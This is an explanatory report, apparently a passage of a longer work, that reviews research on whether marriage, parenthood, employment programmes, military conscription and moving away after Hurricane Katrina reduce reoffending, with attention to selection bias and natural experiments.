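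Critics can argue that nobody has shown the relationship came before the change in the man. They also have good evidence that the wedding itself adds little in the Nordic countries. To settle the rest of the dispute, researchers would need to compare each partner's offending in the months before and after the couple met, but marriage registers and police files don't record when couples meet.

### Parenthood

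The start of a pregnancy is easier to date, and many couples don't plan it. Massenkoff and Rose compared first-time parents with people of the same age who had their first child one to five years later. For example, they compared women who first gave birth at 21 with women who first gave birth at 22 to 26, using only the later mothers' records from before their own pregnancies. The two groups' arrests followed similar trends until the first group's pregnancies began, so the difference after that is a reasonable estimate of the effect of having a child.

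Mothers' arrests fell almost to zero during pregnancy, rose somewhat after the birth and then settled at about half their earlier level. Fathers' arrests fell by about 30 percent during pregnancy and stayed about 20 percent lower over the next three years. These figures cover property, drug, drink-driving and vandalism offences. Neither parent's arrests had begun to fall before conception, whereas arrests decline long before a wedding. Most of the fathers' drop came six to seven months before the birth, when many would have just learned of the pregnancy.

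Pregnancy itself may keep a woman from drinking, driving or going out at night, so the fathers are a better test of a social explanation. Planning is unlikely to explain the results, because arrests of teenage mothers also fell by half, and 78 percent of teenage mothers in national surveys say they had not intended the pregnancy. The findings apply only to pregnancies carried to term, because women who had abortions do not appear in the birth records. Their arrests may have followed a different course.

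Almost all of the lasting decline was among unmarried parents. Massenkoff and Rose cite research showing that only 18 percent of unmarried couples still live together five years after a birth, so supervision by a partner at home is unlikely to explain much of the fathers' improvement.

Arrests fell only briefly after the birth of a second child. Massenkoff and Rose take this as a sign that becoming a parent permanently changes what people want, since a lack of time or money should affect parents after every birth. But the theory of social bonds could explain the pattern equally well, because the risk of losing a first child may already be enough to keep a parent out of trouble.

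They also compared parents of living children with parents whose first child was stillborn after at least 20 weeks of pregnancy. Both groups had conceived and had months to prepare, so the comparison separates the effect of having a child from the effect of the decisions that lead to one. Among unmarried couples, arrests followed nearly the same trend in both groups before the pregnancy. After the birth, the chance of an arrest in a six-month period fell by about one percentage point more among fathers of living children than among fathers whose child was stillborn, or about 17 percent of the average rate. Among mothers, the difference was 0.7 points.

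If grief over losing a child leads some parents to drink or use drugs, their arrests will rise and the comparison will make parenthood look more protective than it is. Massenkoff and Rose found similar results when they looked only at the period starting six months after the birth, but grief can last much longer. The sample is also small, about 500 stillbirths a year, and some stillbirths have causes, such as infection or possibly domestic violence, that may affect arrests in their own right.

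Domestic violence is the large exception to the fall in fathers' arrests. Monthly arrests for it rose from fewer than 10 per 10,000 men just before the birth to about 15 just after. Police arrested 8 percent of unmarried first-time fathers for domestic violence within two years of the birth. The increase offset about half of the fall in other arrests, and it also appeared in the comparison with stillbirths.

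Domestic violence probably did increase after the birth, though women may also have become more willing to call the police once they had a baby. In a national survey that Massenkoff and Rose cite, 1.7 percent of mothers reported physical violence during pregnancy and 3.1 percent in the year after the birth. A researcher who counted only theft and drug offences would class some of these fathers as desisters, even though they had moved from those crimes to violence against the mother of their child.

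### Which partner, and what happens after divorce

The benefits of marriage depend on whom a man marries. In the Danish study of convicted men, 309 of the 9,575 husbands had wives convicted in the previous five years. These men reoffended no less than comparable single men, and their reoffending rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of comparable men whose wives had no conviction. In Sweden, men who married a woman with a deviant history reoffended more. In Norway, by contrast, offending fell faster among men who married a convicted woman, but the researchers described a trend without adjusting for who marries whom.

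The Danish and Swedish results make sense if marriage reduces crime by creating bonds or changing a man's friends. A wife who commits crimes herself has less reason to leave her husband over a burglary, and she may welcome friends that another wife would keep away. Andersen, in *How Delinquent Brothers-in-Law Undo the Crime-Fighting Benefits of Marriage*, reports that a newly married man is more likely to offend if his wife's brother is a criminal.

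Studies disagree on whether men or women benefit more from marriage. Gottlieb and Sugie note that most researchers have found a larger benefit for men, perhaps because men are more likely to find a partner who does not offend. In Sweden, however, marriage was associated with a 62 percent lower rate of reoffending among women and a 45 percent lower rate among men.

Divorce tests whether good conduct outlasts the setting that supported it, a question that also matters for retrained AI models. Offending should stay low after divorce if marriage changes people permanently, but rise again if marriage works only while the spouse is there. Bersani and Doherty (2013), in *When the Ties That Bind Unwind*, found more support for the second view. Offending rose most when longer marriages ended, which fits the idea that these people had more to lose. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful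 2025 replication of the study.

Selection is a problem here as well, because a man's return to crime may be the reason his wife leaves. In Washington State, arrests of husbands for domestic violence rose sharply before a divorce, so the violence often came before the separation. The unmarried fathers are a partial counterexample to the view that good conduct depends on a partner's presence. Their arrests for theft and drugs stayed down for at least three years after the birth, though many had probably stopped living with the mother by then.

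## Jobs, job programmes and reoffending after prison

Researchers have run several randomised trials that assigned jobs by lottery, but there are no such trials of marriage. The job trials help to separate three easily confused claims: that people with jobs offend less than people without them, that finding a job changes a person, and that giving people jobs reduces crime.

Selection could make the first claim true even if the other two are false. A job that a man finds for himself and wants to keep may change him, while a few weeks on a subsidised cleaning crew may not. The cleaning crew may still prevent some burglaries by keeping him busy, without changing him.

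### What a job might do

*What have we Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Work and Crime?*, a review by Uggen and Wakefield (2008), sets out the main explanations for why work might reduce crime. One is that wages reduce the need to steal. The others also appear in Sampson and Laub's theory: a job gives people something to lose, a fixed routine, supervision, and colleagues who may replace delinquent friends.

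These explanations lead to different predictions. If the money matters, a job should reduce theft and drug dealing more than assault, starting with the first pay packet. If the routine matters, any full-time job should help, but only while it lasts. If the stake matters, a job worth keeping should help much more than one that will end in nine weeks.

Results vary by type of crime. *Does employment contribute to desistance?* (Skardhamar and Savolainen, 2012) describes a study of women on probation who used drugs. The women dealt drugs less while employed, as one would expect if wages replaced drug money, but they committed other crimes about as often. In the month-by-month study by Horney, Osgood and Marshall, offenders were more likely to commit property crimes while employed, perhaps because casual jobs gave them things to steal.

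A job may also change how the authorities treat someone. Labriola (2020), in *Post-prison Employment Quality and Future Criminal Justice Contact*, cites the argument that parole officers see a job as a sign of progress and then overlook lapses such as occasional drug use. If so, an employed parolee would return to prison less often than an unemployed one who behaves the same way.

### Offending before the first day at work

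People who find work after prison tend to reoffend less. A study summarised by the Council on Criminal Justice (2023) found that stable work after prison was associated with less recidivism, even among people with long criminal records and little previous work experience. But this may be a selection effect, because people who find and keep jobs may already be less likely to reoffend. Sampson and Laub found that Boston delinquents with stable jobs at ages 17 to 25 committed fewer crimes at ages 25 to 32. Their measure of job stability included work habits such as reliability, so it partly measured the men's own traits.

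As with marriage, even comparing the same man's offending before and after he starts work can make the job look like the cause of a change that began earlier. Skardhamar and Savolainen illustrate this with the life of Wes Moore, the subject of a 2010 book. Worn down by years of drug dealing, he enrolled in Job Corps, an American training programme, and stopped offending. He then worked for a while in menial jobs, grew frustrated with his prospects and went back to selling crack. He offended less after he started work than before, so a within-person comparison would suggest that the jobs reduced his offending, although he had decided to stop before he took them.

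Skardhamar and Savolainen looked at the months around the first day at work to see which change comes first. They started with 6,016 Norwegian men who had at least five convictions for serious offences between 1992 and 2000 and had worked little in the last three of those years. Of these men, 1,063 later took a job that lasted at least six months, starting it at an average age of about 35. The researchers recorded whether each man committed a serious offence in each month, for up to three years before and after he started the job.

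On average, offending fell until the men started work and then levelled off. The researchers also sorted the men by their offending before the job:

| Share of the men | Before the job | After starting it |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | Low throughout | Stayed low |
| 25% | High, then a steep fall | Rose briefly, then fell to a low level |
| 2% | Highest, falling but still frequent | Kept falling |

Nearly three quarters of the men had almost stopped offending well before they found work, and most of the others were offending much less by then. The published version of the study, *Changes in criminal offending around the time of job entry* (2014), covers 783 men and reaches the same conclusion. Fewer than 2 percent of them followed the pattern that the idea of a turning point predicts, starting work while still active in crime and then offending substantially less.

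This is good evidence that a job seldom starts desistance, at least in Norway, but weaker evidence that jobs have no effect. Like the Norwegian marriage data, these records lack a comparison group, and some of the workers might have gone back to crime without a job. Men who stayed in work continued to improve a little, and losing a job was associated with a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the monthly risk of an offence. But, as with men who separate from their wives, a return to drugs may explain both the job loss and the crime.

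Norway's welfare system may also matter. Norwegian men can live on benefits until they feel ready to work, whereas an American may have to take a job soon after release because he needs the money or his parole requires it. More Americans may therefore start work while they are still offending.

### Jobs by lottery

The National Supported Work programme, which researchers evaluated with a randomised trial, ran in the United States from 1975 to 1977. It offered minimum-wage jobs, usually for a year, to people recently out of prison, drug users in treatment and young school dropouts, among others. Participants worked in crews of eight to ten under closer supervision than in an ordinary job.

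CrimeSolutions' *National Supported Work Demonstration Project*, a review on a US Justice Department site, describes the sociologist Christopher Uggen's 2000 reanalysis of the trial. Uggen used data on more than 3,000 people in nine cities, all with an arrest record. The programme had randomly assigned them to the job offer or a control group, and they reported their work, crimes and arrests every nine months for up to three years. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many arrests they had or how soon the first one came.

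Uggen then divided the sample by age. Among people aged 27 or older, those with the job offer were less likely to report crimes and arrests than those without it. Among younger people, the offer made no significant difference. One plausible reason is that older offenders are more often ready to change and can make use of a job.

This well-known result has not held up well. Nguyen, Thomas and Tostlebe (2023), in *Revisiting the relationship between age, employment, and recidivism*, closely reproduced Uggen's figures but found that the difference between age groups appeared only at the three-year follow-up and that small flaws in the data could account for it. They also found no significant difference by age in three other job and support programmes, which ran at various times between 1976 and 2008.

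Subgroup results need such checks because chance alone produces many of them. If a programme has no effect and a researcher makes 12 independent comparisons, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual significance test.

Of those three programmes, the Center for Employment Opportunities (CEO) in New York had the most encouraging trial results. Redcross, Millenky and colleagues (2012), in *More Than a Job*, followed 977 parolees for three years. The typical participant was 34 years old, with seven previous convictions and five years in state prison. A randomly chosen 568 of them were offered a temporary job. They worked in crews of about six for four days a week, received their pay at the end of each day, and spent the fifth day with a job coach. The other 409 got basic help looking for work.

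Over the three years, 43 percent of the people offered a job had a new conviction, compared with 49 percent of the control group. The shares who spent time in prison or jail were 58 and 65 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in arrests. The reduction in convictions was significant only by the trial's lenient standard, which allows a 10 percent risk of a false positive.

Redcross and colleagues also separated people who joined within three months of leaving prison, the group CEO was designed for, from those who came later:

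| Outcome within three years | Joined early, job offer | Joined early, control | Joined later, job offer | Joined later, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 49% | 59% | 47% | 51% |
| Any conviction | 44% | 57% | 43% | 46% |
| Felony conviction | 16% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 32% | 46% | 36% | 37% |
| Time in prison or jail | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |

Among the early joiners, the offer of a job reduced convictions by about 13 percentage points, but the whole reduction was in misdemeanours, the less serious crimes. It is also not certain that early joiners benefited more than late ones, because the difference between the two groups was significant for misdemeanours and time in jail, but not for arrests or for convictions overall. The subgroup result is still more credible than most, because there was a reason in advance to expect a larger effect among early joiners.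 People with at least four previous convictions also gained more than those with fewer.

The benefit is very unlikely to have come from lasting employment. Participants spent only nine weeks on average in the temporary jobs, and after the first year about 30 percent of each group had work in any given quarter. Among early joiners, the programme prevented first relapses mainly in the first year, when 35 percent of those offered a job were arrested, convicted or locked up, compared with 47 percent of the control group. The jobs may have helped some people get through the months when relapse is most likely.

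A larger trial did not repeat this success. According to MDRC, the research organisation that ran both trials, more than 1,800 men just out of prison in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and St. Paul were randomly assigned in 2007 and 2008 to a temporary job or to help finding one. Redcross et al. (2010) reported that about a third of each group was arrested in the first year. The men offered a temporary job had no fewer arrests than the others, even in the months when they were much more likely to be working.

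Redcross and colleagues suggest that New York did better because its small crews allowed supervisors to become mentors. The four Midwestern programmes did not use such crews, and the New York participants were more likely than the control group to feel connected to staff. But National Supported Work also used supervised crews and had no overall effect, so supervised crews are not enough by themselves.

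Later programmes tried to improve on the model. Early results in the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Enhanced Transitional Jobs Demonstration* (2016) suggest that two of three programmes for people leaving prison reduced recidivism, mostly among those at highest risk. The same pattern appeared in New York, which makes it more believable.

A 2005 meta-analysis by Christy Visher, Laura Winterfield and Mark Coggeshall, cited by Skardhamar and Savolainen, pooled eight older trials and found an average effect of 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The meta-analysis predates the New York and Midwestern results. CrimeSolutions rates job training and career help after release as ineffective at reducing crime.

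### Wages and the kind of job

Prisoners have little say over whether they come out during a boom or a slump, so economists have used the timing of release as a natural experiment to study ordinary jobs rather than subsidised ones. *Local Labor Markets and Criminal Recidivism* (Yang, 2016) covers about four million people released in 43 American states between 2000 and 2013. It compares people who returned to the same county at different times, adjusting for their characteristics and for changes over time that affected every county.

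People returned to prison less often if they were released when local wages for low-skilled workers were higher. The usual rise in wages over a business cycle reduced the risk by 2.3 to 4.0 percent. If 40 in 100 people would otherwise return to prison, that means roughly one or two fewer. Wages mattered most in industries more willing to hire people with a record, such as construction and manufacturing.

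The kind of job also seems to matter. Schnepel (2018), in *Good jobs and recidivism*, studied 1.7 million releases from California prisons between 1993 and 2008. Recidivism fell when there were more openings in construction and manufacturing at the time of release. Openings in lower-paid work, which people with criminal records can get more easily, made no difference. Labriola cites a French study with a similar result for manufacturing.

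These studies largely avoid the problem of selection, but they measure the effect of a labour market rather than of having a job. A former prisoner may stay out of trouble because his sister got a pay rise and can let him live with her. A boom can also increase reoffending by giving thieves more to steal. Yang's estimate combines all these effects.

Labriola came closer to measuring the effect of the job itself by following individuals, using data on 10,794 people paroled in Michigan in 2003. Labriola rated industries by their pay, how long people stayed in their jobs, their employers' general wage level and union membership. Manufacturing, transport and warehousing rated highest. Employment services, which includes temp agencies, rated lowest, although it provided about a fifth of all the parolees' work.

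Labriola compared similar people by using the same kind of weighting that Sampson, Laub and Wimer used for marriage. Parolees whose first job was in one of the best industries were less likely to be arrested in the next two years than those who started in employment services. A broader comparison of good and bad industries gave mixed results. Parolees with good jobs were also less likely to return to prison than those with no job, but parolees with bad jobs were not.

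Bad jobs did not help people stay out of prison, which suggests that lenient parole officers are not the main reason why workers stay out. But weighting cannot adjust for what a factory manager notices in an interview, so selection into good jobs could still explain some of Labriola's results.

Few former prisoners get the jobs that seem to help. Harris and Severance (2026) studied about 170,000 people released from California prisons between 2015 and 2019 and found that nearly half never had a job outside prison. *Employment Before, During, and After Prison in California*, PPIC's full report on the same research, shows that 44 percent worked after their release, mostly in low-paid, short-term jobs.

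### Why a programme can fail even if work matters

Most of the trials tested jobs unlike the ones that seem to help. Yang notes that subsidised jobs often paid the minimum wage and often did not lead to a regular job. Schnepel adds in *Can jobs reduce recidivism?* that a construction job that starts early in the morning can keep a man away from criminal friends, while a programme may put him on a crew with other people just out of jail.

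A programme whose participants soon lose their jobs is also a poor test of whether steady work reduces reoffending. Suppose a steady job would reduce a man's risk of reoffending from 50 to 40 percent, and a programme puts an extra 5 men in every 100 into steady jobs. Reoffending in the whole group would then fall by only half a percentage point. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, and the New York trial had fewer than a thousand people in total.

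This explanation does not apply to the Midwestern trial. For several months the men there were much more likely to be working, but police arrested them just as often. That counts against the idea that earning a wage and being busy all day are enough to reduce crime, at least when the job is temporary. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a stake in keeping a job reduces crime, because a man has little to lose in a job that is about to end.

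Work can also be a sign of change instead of its cause. The criminologists Shawn Bushway and Robert Apel proposed in 2012 that job programmes may therefore be useful even if they reform nobody. Getting up at five every morning to work for the minimum wage is easier for a man who has given up crime than for one who is out all night, so finishing a programme gives employers some evidence of a change they cannot see directly.

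Suppose 100 men start a programme that has no effect on crime. As in the earlier example of selection, half are ready to stop, and 20 percent of those men will reoffend, compared with 60 percent of the rest. Forty of the ready men finish the programme, and ten of the others do.

| | Ready men | Unready men | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 40 | 10 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Dropped out | 10 | 40 | 26 of 50 (52%) |
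| All | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A randomised trial would correctly find that the programme has no effect on reoffending. But an employer who hires only men who finished takes on a group with a 28 percent risk of reoffending instead of 40 percent. Finishing is a useful signal to employers only if the programme is demanding enough for unready men to drop out. If the organisers paid a large bonus for finishing, more of the unready men would stay and employers would learn less from a certificate.

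The trials give little reason to expect that a temporary job will reduce reoffending among former prisoners in general. They give some support for offering supervised, paid work to high-risk people in the first months after release, though the New York results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. None of the trials offered well-paid permanent jobs, so they don't show whether such a job could lead a man to stop offending if he has not already begun to. The Norwegian records suggest that few men find a steady job on their own before they have begun to stop.

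## Military service as a turning point for delinquent young men

An army can conscript a man even if he has no wish to stop offending, and several countries have chosen conscripts partly by chance. Researchers can therefore study military service with much less selection bias than marriage or work. Their results are mostly evidence against the popular idea that military service makes delinquents stop offending.

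### What the army offered

Laub and Sampson argue that military service can "knife off" a man's past, a phrase sociologists first used about army recruits, and that it may do so more sharply than marriage. *Turning Points in Life* (1991) describes the recruit as entering a world in which his past "has no importance". A 19-year-old who has been in reform school might find himself at a training camp three states away, where he can't see his old friends and a sergeant controls his day from the moment he wakes. The recruit also draws regular pay and may learn to repair engines.

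That study used four long-running samples of American men born between 1904 and 1930. The men recalled military service, rather than the war in general, as the experience that changed their lives. Their recollections are useful evidence, but a man cannot know how his life would have gone if he had not served.

American veterans of the Second World War also had the G.I. Bill, a 1944 law that paid for their education and training. Sampson and Laub examined its effects in a 1996 paper on the Boston men, both delinquent and non-delinquent. Overseas duty, schooling in the service and training under the G.I. Bill were each associated with better and steadier jobs later, even after adjustment for childhood differences and family background. The G.I. Bill helped men with a delinquent past more than the others, especially if they had entered the service young.

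These outcomes concern careers rather than crime, so they support the theory only indirectly, through the link between stable work and desistance. Selection is also a concern. Men chose whether to use the G.I. Bill, and the law excluded anyone with a dishonourable discharge, so the delinquents who trained under it had already completed their service without serious trouble.

### Conscripts chosen by chance

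Argentina drafted men by public lottery. Each year officials randomly assigned a number from 1 to 1,000 to each three-digit ending of the national ID, from 000 to 999. Men with numbers above a cutoff had to serve if they passed a medical examination. *Conscription and Crime* (Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky, 2011) used the lottery to study about 1.2 million men born between 1958 and 1962.

Some men with high numbers failed the medical or faked an illness, and some with low numbers volunteered. The researchers therefore compared everyone with a high number to everyone with a low one. A high number raised the share of men who served by 66 percentage points and the share with an adult criminal record by 0.18 points. Dividing 0.18 by 0.66, as in any instrumental-variable estimate, gives the effect of service, which is an increase of about 0.27 points over a normal rate of 6.8 percent, or 27 extra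 men with a record for every 10,000 conscripts.

Disappointment at drawing a high number does not seem to explain the increase. Men born in 1976 went through the lottery, but the government ended conscription before they served, and those with high numbers got into no more trouble with the law than those with low ones.

The Argentine data do not include juvenile offences, so they cannot show what happened to delinquents. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 conscripts were delinquents and service kept 25 of them from getting an adult record. If service also led 52 of the other 9,500 to get one, the number of conscripts with a record would still rise by 27.

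*Does Peacetime Military Service Affect Crime?* (Albæk, Leth-Petersen and colleagues, 2013) used Danish records, which do identify young offenders, to study 11,563 men from eastern Denmark who were born in 1964 and fit to serve. Of these, 956 had been convicted of a crime committed at ages 15 to 17. In the Danish lottery, a low number meant service, normally for three to twelve months. Over 80 percent of the men with the lowest numbers served, compared with about 20 percent of those with the highest.

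Among the young offenders, service reduced property crime by about 0.4 offences per man up to 1990, or roughly 30 percent. It had no clear effect on their violent crime, or on any crime by men without a youth record. The drop in property crime is the best result for military service in any of the draft studies, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about 0.8 fewer offences per man.

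A later study of a larger group did not find this effect either. *Does peacetime military service affect crime?* (Lyk-Jensen, 2018) used the same lottery to study all eligible Danish men born between 1976 and 1983. Service did not change their risk of conviction for any kind of crime, and juvenile offenders benefited no more than anyone else.

Chance also played a part in Sweden, although there was no lottery. Young men took a series of tests at about 18, and a randomly assigned draft board official reviewed the results. Between 1990 and 1996, some officials sent many more men into service than others. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2019), in *The Causal Effect of Military Conscription on Crime*, used these differences much as the other researchers used lottery numbers.

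They found that service increased crime between the ages of 23 and 30. The probability of a conviction after service rose by 32 percent, according to *Social Policies as Crime Control* (2022), a report that Hjalmarsson wrote for the Swedish policy institute SNS. The increase came mainly from the men the army was supposed to help, those who had offended before or grew up in disadvantaged homes.

The Swedish estimate applies only to borderline men, whom one official would have conscripted and another would have exempted. But a delinquent with middling test scores may well have been one of them, so the result is probably relevant here. Daniel Almén's thesis, as summarised by Stockholm University, used a different natural experiment and found that Swedish conscription after 2000 also increased crime, mainly theft.

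### Offending in uniform and afterwards

A man confined to barracks has few chances to commit crimes such as burglary. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it can reduce crime without changing the man himself. Whether he behaves better after he leaves is a separate question for any placement, including a job programme or a hostel.

Suppose 100 delinquents would commit 60 offences over the next year and 180 over the four years after that if they did not enlist. The army takes them for the first year and prevents 40 of the 60 offences. The table shows three things that could happen next.

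| | Year of service | Next four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Service, no lasting change | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Service, offending a quarter lower afterwards | 20 | 135 | 155 |
| Service, offending a quarter higher afterwards | 20 | 225 | 245 |

In the second row, a researcher who looks only at the total would conclude that the army had succeeded, although no man has changed. In the last row, the same researcher would find almost no effect, although the army first prevented a good deal of crime and then caused slightly more than it had prevented.

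The Swedish results resemble those in the last row of the table. In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, Hjalmarsson and Lindquist report that conscripts committed fewer offences while they were serving, especially drug, alcohol and traffic offences, but the benefit did not last. The Argentine figures leave out the period of service because military courts dealt with crimes by serving conscripts. The army may therefore have prevented some offences that the study could not count.

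The Danish total, by contrast, includes the months in uniform, so Albæk and colleagues also made separate estimates for each year after a man entered service. The young offenders' probability of committing a property crime fell by 22 percentage points in the first year and 16 in the second. It was still about 11 points lower in each of the next three years, but by the seventh year the difference had almost disappeared. More than half of the five-year reduction came in the first two years, when many of the men were still in uniform for part of that time.

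The reductions in years three to five look like evidence of a real change, though perhaps not a permanent one, but they may partly reflect a chance difference between the groups. The same method also gives reductions of 15 and 13 points for the two years *before* service, when there should have been none. Neither figure is statistically significant, which Albæk and colleagues take as reassurance that the lottery worked, but both are larger than the reductions in years three to five. In the published version, Albæk, Leth-Petersen and colleagues (2017) conclude only that incapacitation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

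Some placements seem to work mainly after they end. SNS's report describes a randomised trial with 1,634 disadvantaged high-school students in Chicago. The offer of an eight-week summer programme with a paid job reduced violence by 43 percent over 16 months, mostly after the programme had finished. In a similar programme in New York, the clear reduction in arrests came during the summer. The students in both cities went home every evening, so a placement doesn't have to remove people from their surroundings to affect what they do later.

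### Why the results differ

War is the most obvious difference between the studies. *Drawn Into Violence* (Lindo and Stoecker, 2014) used the American draft lotteries of the Vietnam era and prisoners' birth dates. By 1979, service had raised white men's probability of being in prison for a violent crime by 0.34 percentage points, while draft eligibility had reduced imprisonment for non-violent crime. Researchers have not found a comparable rise in violence among Australian veterans of the same war.

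In Argentina, the effect of military service on crime was more than three times larger for men who served during the 1982 Falklands (Malvinas) War, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. But only about 12,500 of the 202,500 conscripts from those birth years took part in the fighting. The difference between wartime and peacetime service was also not statistically significant when Galiani and colleagues compared only men born within a few years of each other. Service raised crime in peacetime too, in both Argentina and Sweden, so the trauma of war cannot be the whole explanation.

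A second possibility is that service keeps young men out of the labour market for a time. Argentine conscripts committed more property crime and fraud but no more murders, which fits this account, and men liable for two years in the navy fared worse than those liable for one year in the army. Galiani and colleagues point out that ports may also have exposed sailors to more crime. Two decades later, conscripts were slightly less likely to hold formal jobs, and their earnings were less than 1 percent lower. Such small losses would have to be concentrated among a few men to account for much crime.

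The 2016 working paper *The Causal Effect of Military Conscription on Crime and the Labor Market* reports that in Sweden, disadvantaged men earned less after service and were more likely to draw unemployment and welfare benefits, while men from better-off homes earned more. In Denmark, by contrast, *The Opportunity Costs of Mandatory Military Service* found that men of high ability lost about $23,000 over a lifetime and men of low ability lost nothing. Danish service may have done less harm because the men most at risk of offending had less to lose by being away.

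The company a conscript keeps may matter even more. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist attribute much of the Swedish increase to the men conscripts met in service. This complicates the idea of a clean break, because an army that separates a delinquent from his old friends may house him with another delinquent. SNS's report recommends that the Swedish forces avoid putting the highest-risk men together and help disadvantaged conscripts find work or a course of study when they leave.

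The G.I. Bill gave the Boston men help of that kind. Albæk and colleagues cite lottery research by Joshua Angrist and Stacey Chen in which the Vietnam-era G.I. Bill increased veterans' schooling, so the benefit can do what Sampson and Laub thought it did. Violence among those veterans still rose, though it might have risen more without the benefit. No study has directly tested the effect of such benefits by comparing men who did the same service with and without them. The Danish result, if real, suggests another route away from crime, since service did not improve the young offenders' education or employment.

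Age at entry seems to have had opposite effects in Boston and Argentina. The Boston men gained more if they entered young. In Argentina the harm was clear among men called up at 18 and close to zero among earlier generations called up at 21. Employers had to keep the older conscripts' jobs open, which may explain part of the difference, though much else changed between those generations. Service may also affect younger men more strongly, for better when it leads to a trade and for worse when it delays one.

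The Boston findings may therefore be right about men who left the forces with free training and good prospects of work, though they rest on comparisons that cannot rule out selection effects. The draft studies do not support the broader claim that distance from home, discipline and a strict routine are enough to make a delinquent stop offending. A conscript's ties to his sergeant and unit usually end on a fixed date, like ties formed in a temporary job. Unless service has led to a job, a qualification or a relationship that he wants to keep, he goes home with little more to lose than when he left.

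## Moving away: released prisoners after Hurricane Katrina

Moving to another city tests whether people stop offending once they are cut off from their old friends and places, and it tests this better than army service does. A released prisoner who moves may stay away for good, while a conscript goes home when his service ends.

Few released prisoners move far from their old homes. *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (Kirk, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates from Michigan that about a third of prisoners initially settle within half a mile of their old address, and 60 percent within five miles. They return to the same friends and chances to offend.

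Selection bias complicates comparisons between released prisoners who go home and those who don't. A man who picks a city where he knows nobody may be unusually determined to stop offending. The bias can also run the other way, if he leaves because he owes money to a dealer or because his family won't have him back.

### What the storm changed

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and the flooding did the most damage in the poor, mostly minority neighbourhoods of New Orleans where released prisoners usually lived. Many of them could not go home even if they wanted to. The sociologist David Kirk used this to study the effect of moving on reoffending in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* (Kirk, 2009).

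Kirk compared parolees from the New Orleans area released between September 2001 and February 2002 with those released between September 2005 and February 2006. About a quarter of the earlier group and half of the later group went to a different parish, Louisiana's version of a county, from the one where they had lived before prison. The share going to Baton Rouge rose from 2 to 11 percent.

Released prisoners who moved away went back to prison less often, but accounts of the study differ on how much less. According to a press release, *Moving away lowers re-incarceration risk for parolees* (2009), they were 15 percent less likely to return within a year. Kirk and colleagues later gave the figure as 15 percentage points. A 15 percent cut would lower a 40 percent risk to 34 percent, while a 15-point cut would lower it to 25 percent.

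The difference is in percentage points. In a 2011 National Institute of Justice seminar, *Going Home (or Not)*, Kirk reported that almost 40 percent of those who went home were locked up again within a year, and that the rate for movers was about 10 points lower. These rates are high because they count local jails, federal prisons and prisons in other states as well as Louisiana's own. On this broad measure, the gap reached 15 points only by the third year, when the rates were 69 percent for those who went home and 54 percent for movers.

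### Working out the effect

Kirk treated the storm as an instrumental variable, like the Argentine draft lottery. It changed where people lived, and he assumed it affected their behaviour in no other way. His statistical model adjusts for many local conditions, but the method is basically a division. The table applies his three-year rates and the shares who moved to two imaginary groups of 2,000 people.

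| | Released before the storm | Released after the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Went home | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Went home and returned to prison (69%) | 1,035 | 690 |
| Moved away | 500 | 1,000 |
| Moved away and returned to prison (54%) | 270 | 540 |
| All who returned to prison | 1,305 (65.25%) | 1,230 (61.5%) |

After the storm, the share returning to prison is 3.75 percentage points lower and the share moving away is 25 points higher. Dividing 3.75 by 0.25 gives a 15-point reduction in the chance of returning to prison for people who moved because of the storm. This calculation uses only each group's totals, so it doesn't matter if the 500 early movers were unusually determined, provided the later group contains just as many such people.

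The 15-point estimate applies only to people who moved because of the storm. They had not planned to leave, so they may differ from people who would volunteer for a relocation programme.

The division also magnifies any other effect of the storm. Suppose that parole officers became more lenient after Katrina and that this cut returns to prison by 2 points. Moving would then explain only 1.75 of the 3.75 points, and its true effect would be 7 points instead of 15. If officers had instead become stricter and this had raised returns by 2 points, the true effect of moving would be 23 points.

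### Three years, then eight

A move might only postpone the next crime. A man can find new accomplices in Baton Rouge, and the police there will get to know him if he keeps stealing. If moving only causes a delay, the movers' rate of return to prison would eventually catch up with that of the people who went home.

*Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime* (Kirk, 2012) found no such catching up over three years. Movers who had stayed out of prison were never more likely to return to it than people who had gone home and stayed out equally long. The figures from the seminar imply the same. Of every 100 people who went home, roughly 60 were still free after a year, and 29 of those (48 percent) returned to prison in the next two years. Of every 100 movers, about 70 were still free after a year, and 24 of those (34 percent) returned in the next two.

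*Hurricane Katrina gave former prisoners a fresh start in new cities* (Kirk, 2020) reports that an estimated 46 percent of those who moved returned to prison within eight years, compared with 59 percent of those who went home. Both figures are lower than the three-year ones, so they must come from a narrower measure, but the 13-point gap is similar. *Home Free* (Bersani, 2022), a review of Kirk's book of the same name, reports that women, white people and those leaving prison for the first time benefited most from moving.

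On average, the movers went to areas with slightly higher unemployment and slightly lower wages than the areas others returned to, so better surroundings do not explain why the movers did better. This is surprising because *Neighborhood effects and consequences of criminal justice contact* cites research in which moving to a worse area raised recidivism. But outside a natural experiment, a man may move to a worse area because he has lost his job or started using drugs again, and either could lead to crime on its own.

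Distance seems to matter more than the quality of the destination. Kirk found that moving farther helped more, though each extra mile added less. Kirk and colleagues cite two other studies with consistent results. Young delinquents who left London had fewer reconvictions than those who stayed, and violence fell among Chicago adolescents who left the city but rose among those who moved within it. Neither study could rule out the possibility that those who left already differed from the others.

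*Neighborhood Influences on Violent Reoffending Risk in Released Prisoners*, a Swedish study, found no significant difference in violent reoffending between 25,696 people who changed neighbourhood and 21,530 who did not. Many of those moves may have been only a few streets long, and the comparison adjusted only for age, so the result is weak evidence against Kirk's finding.

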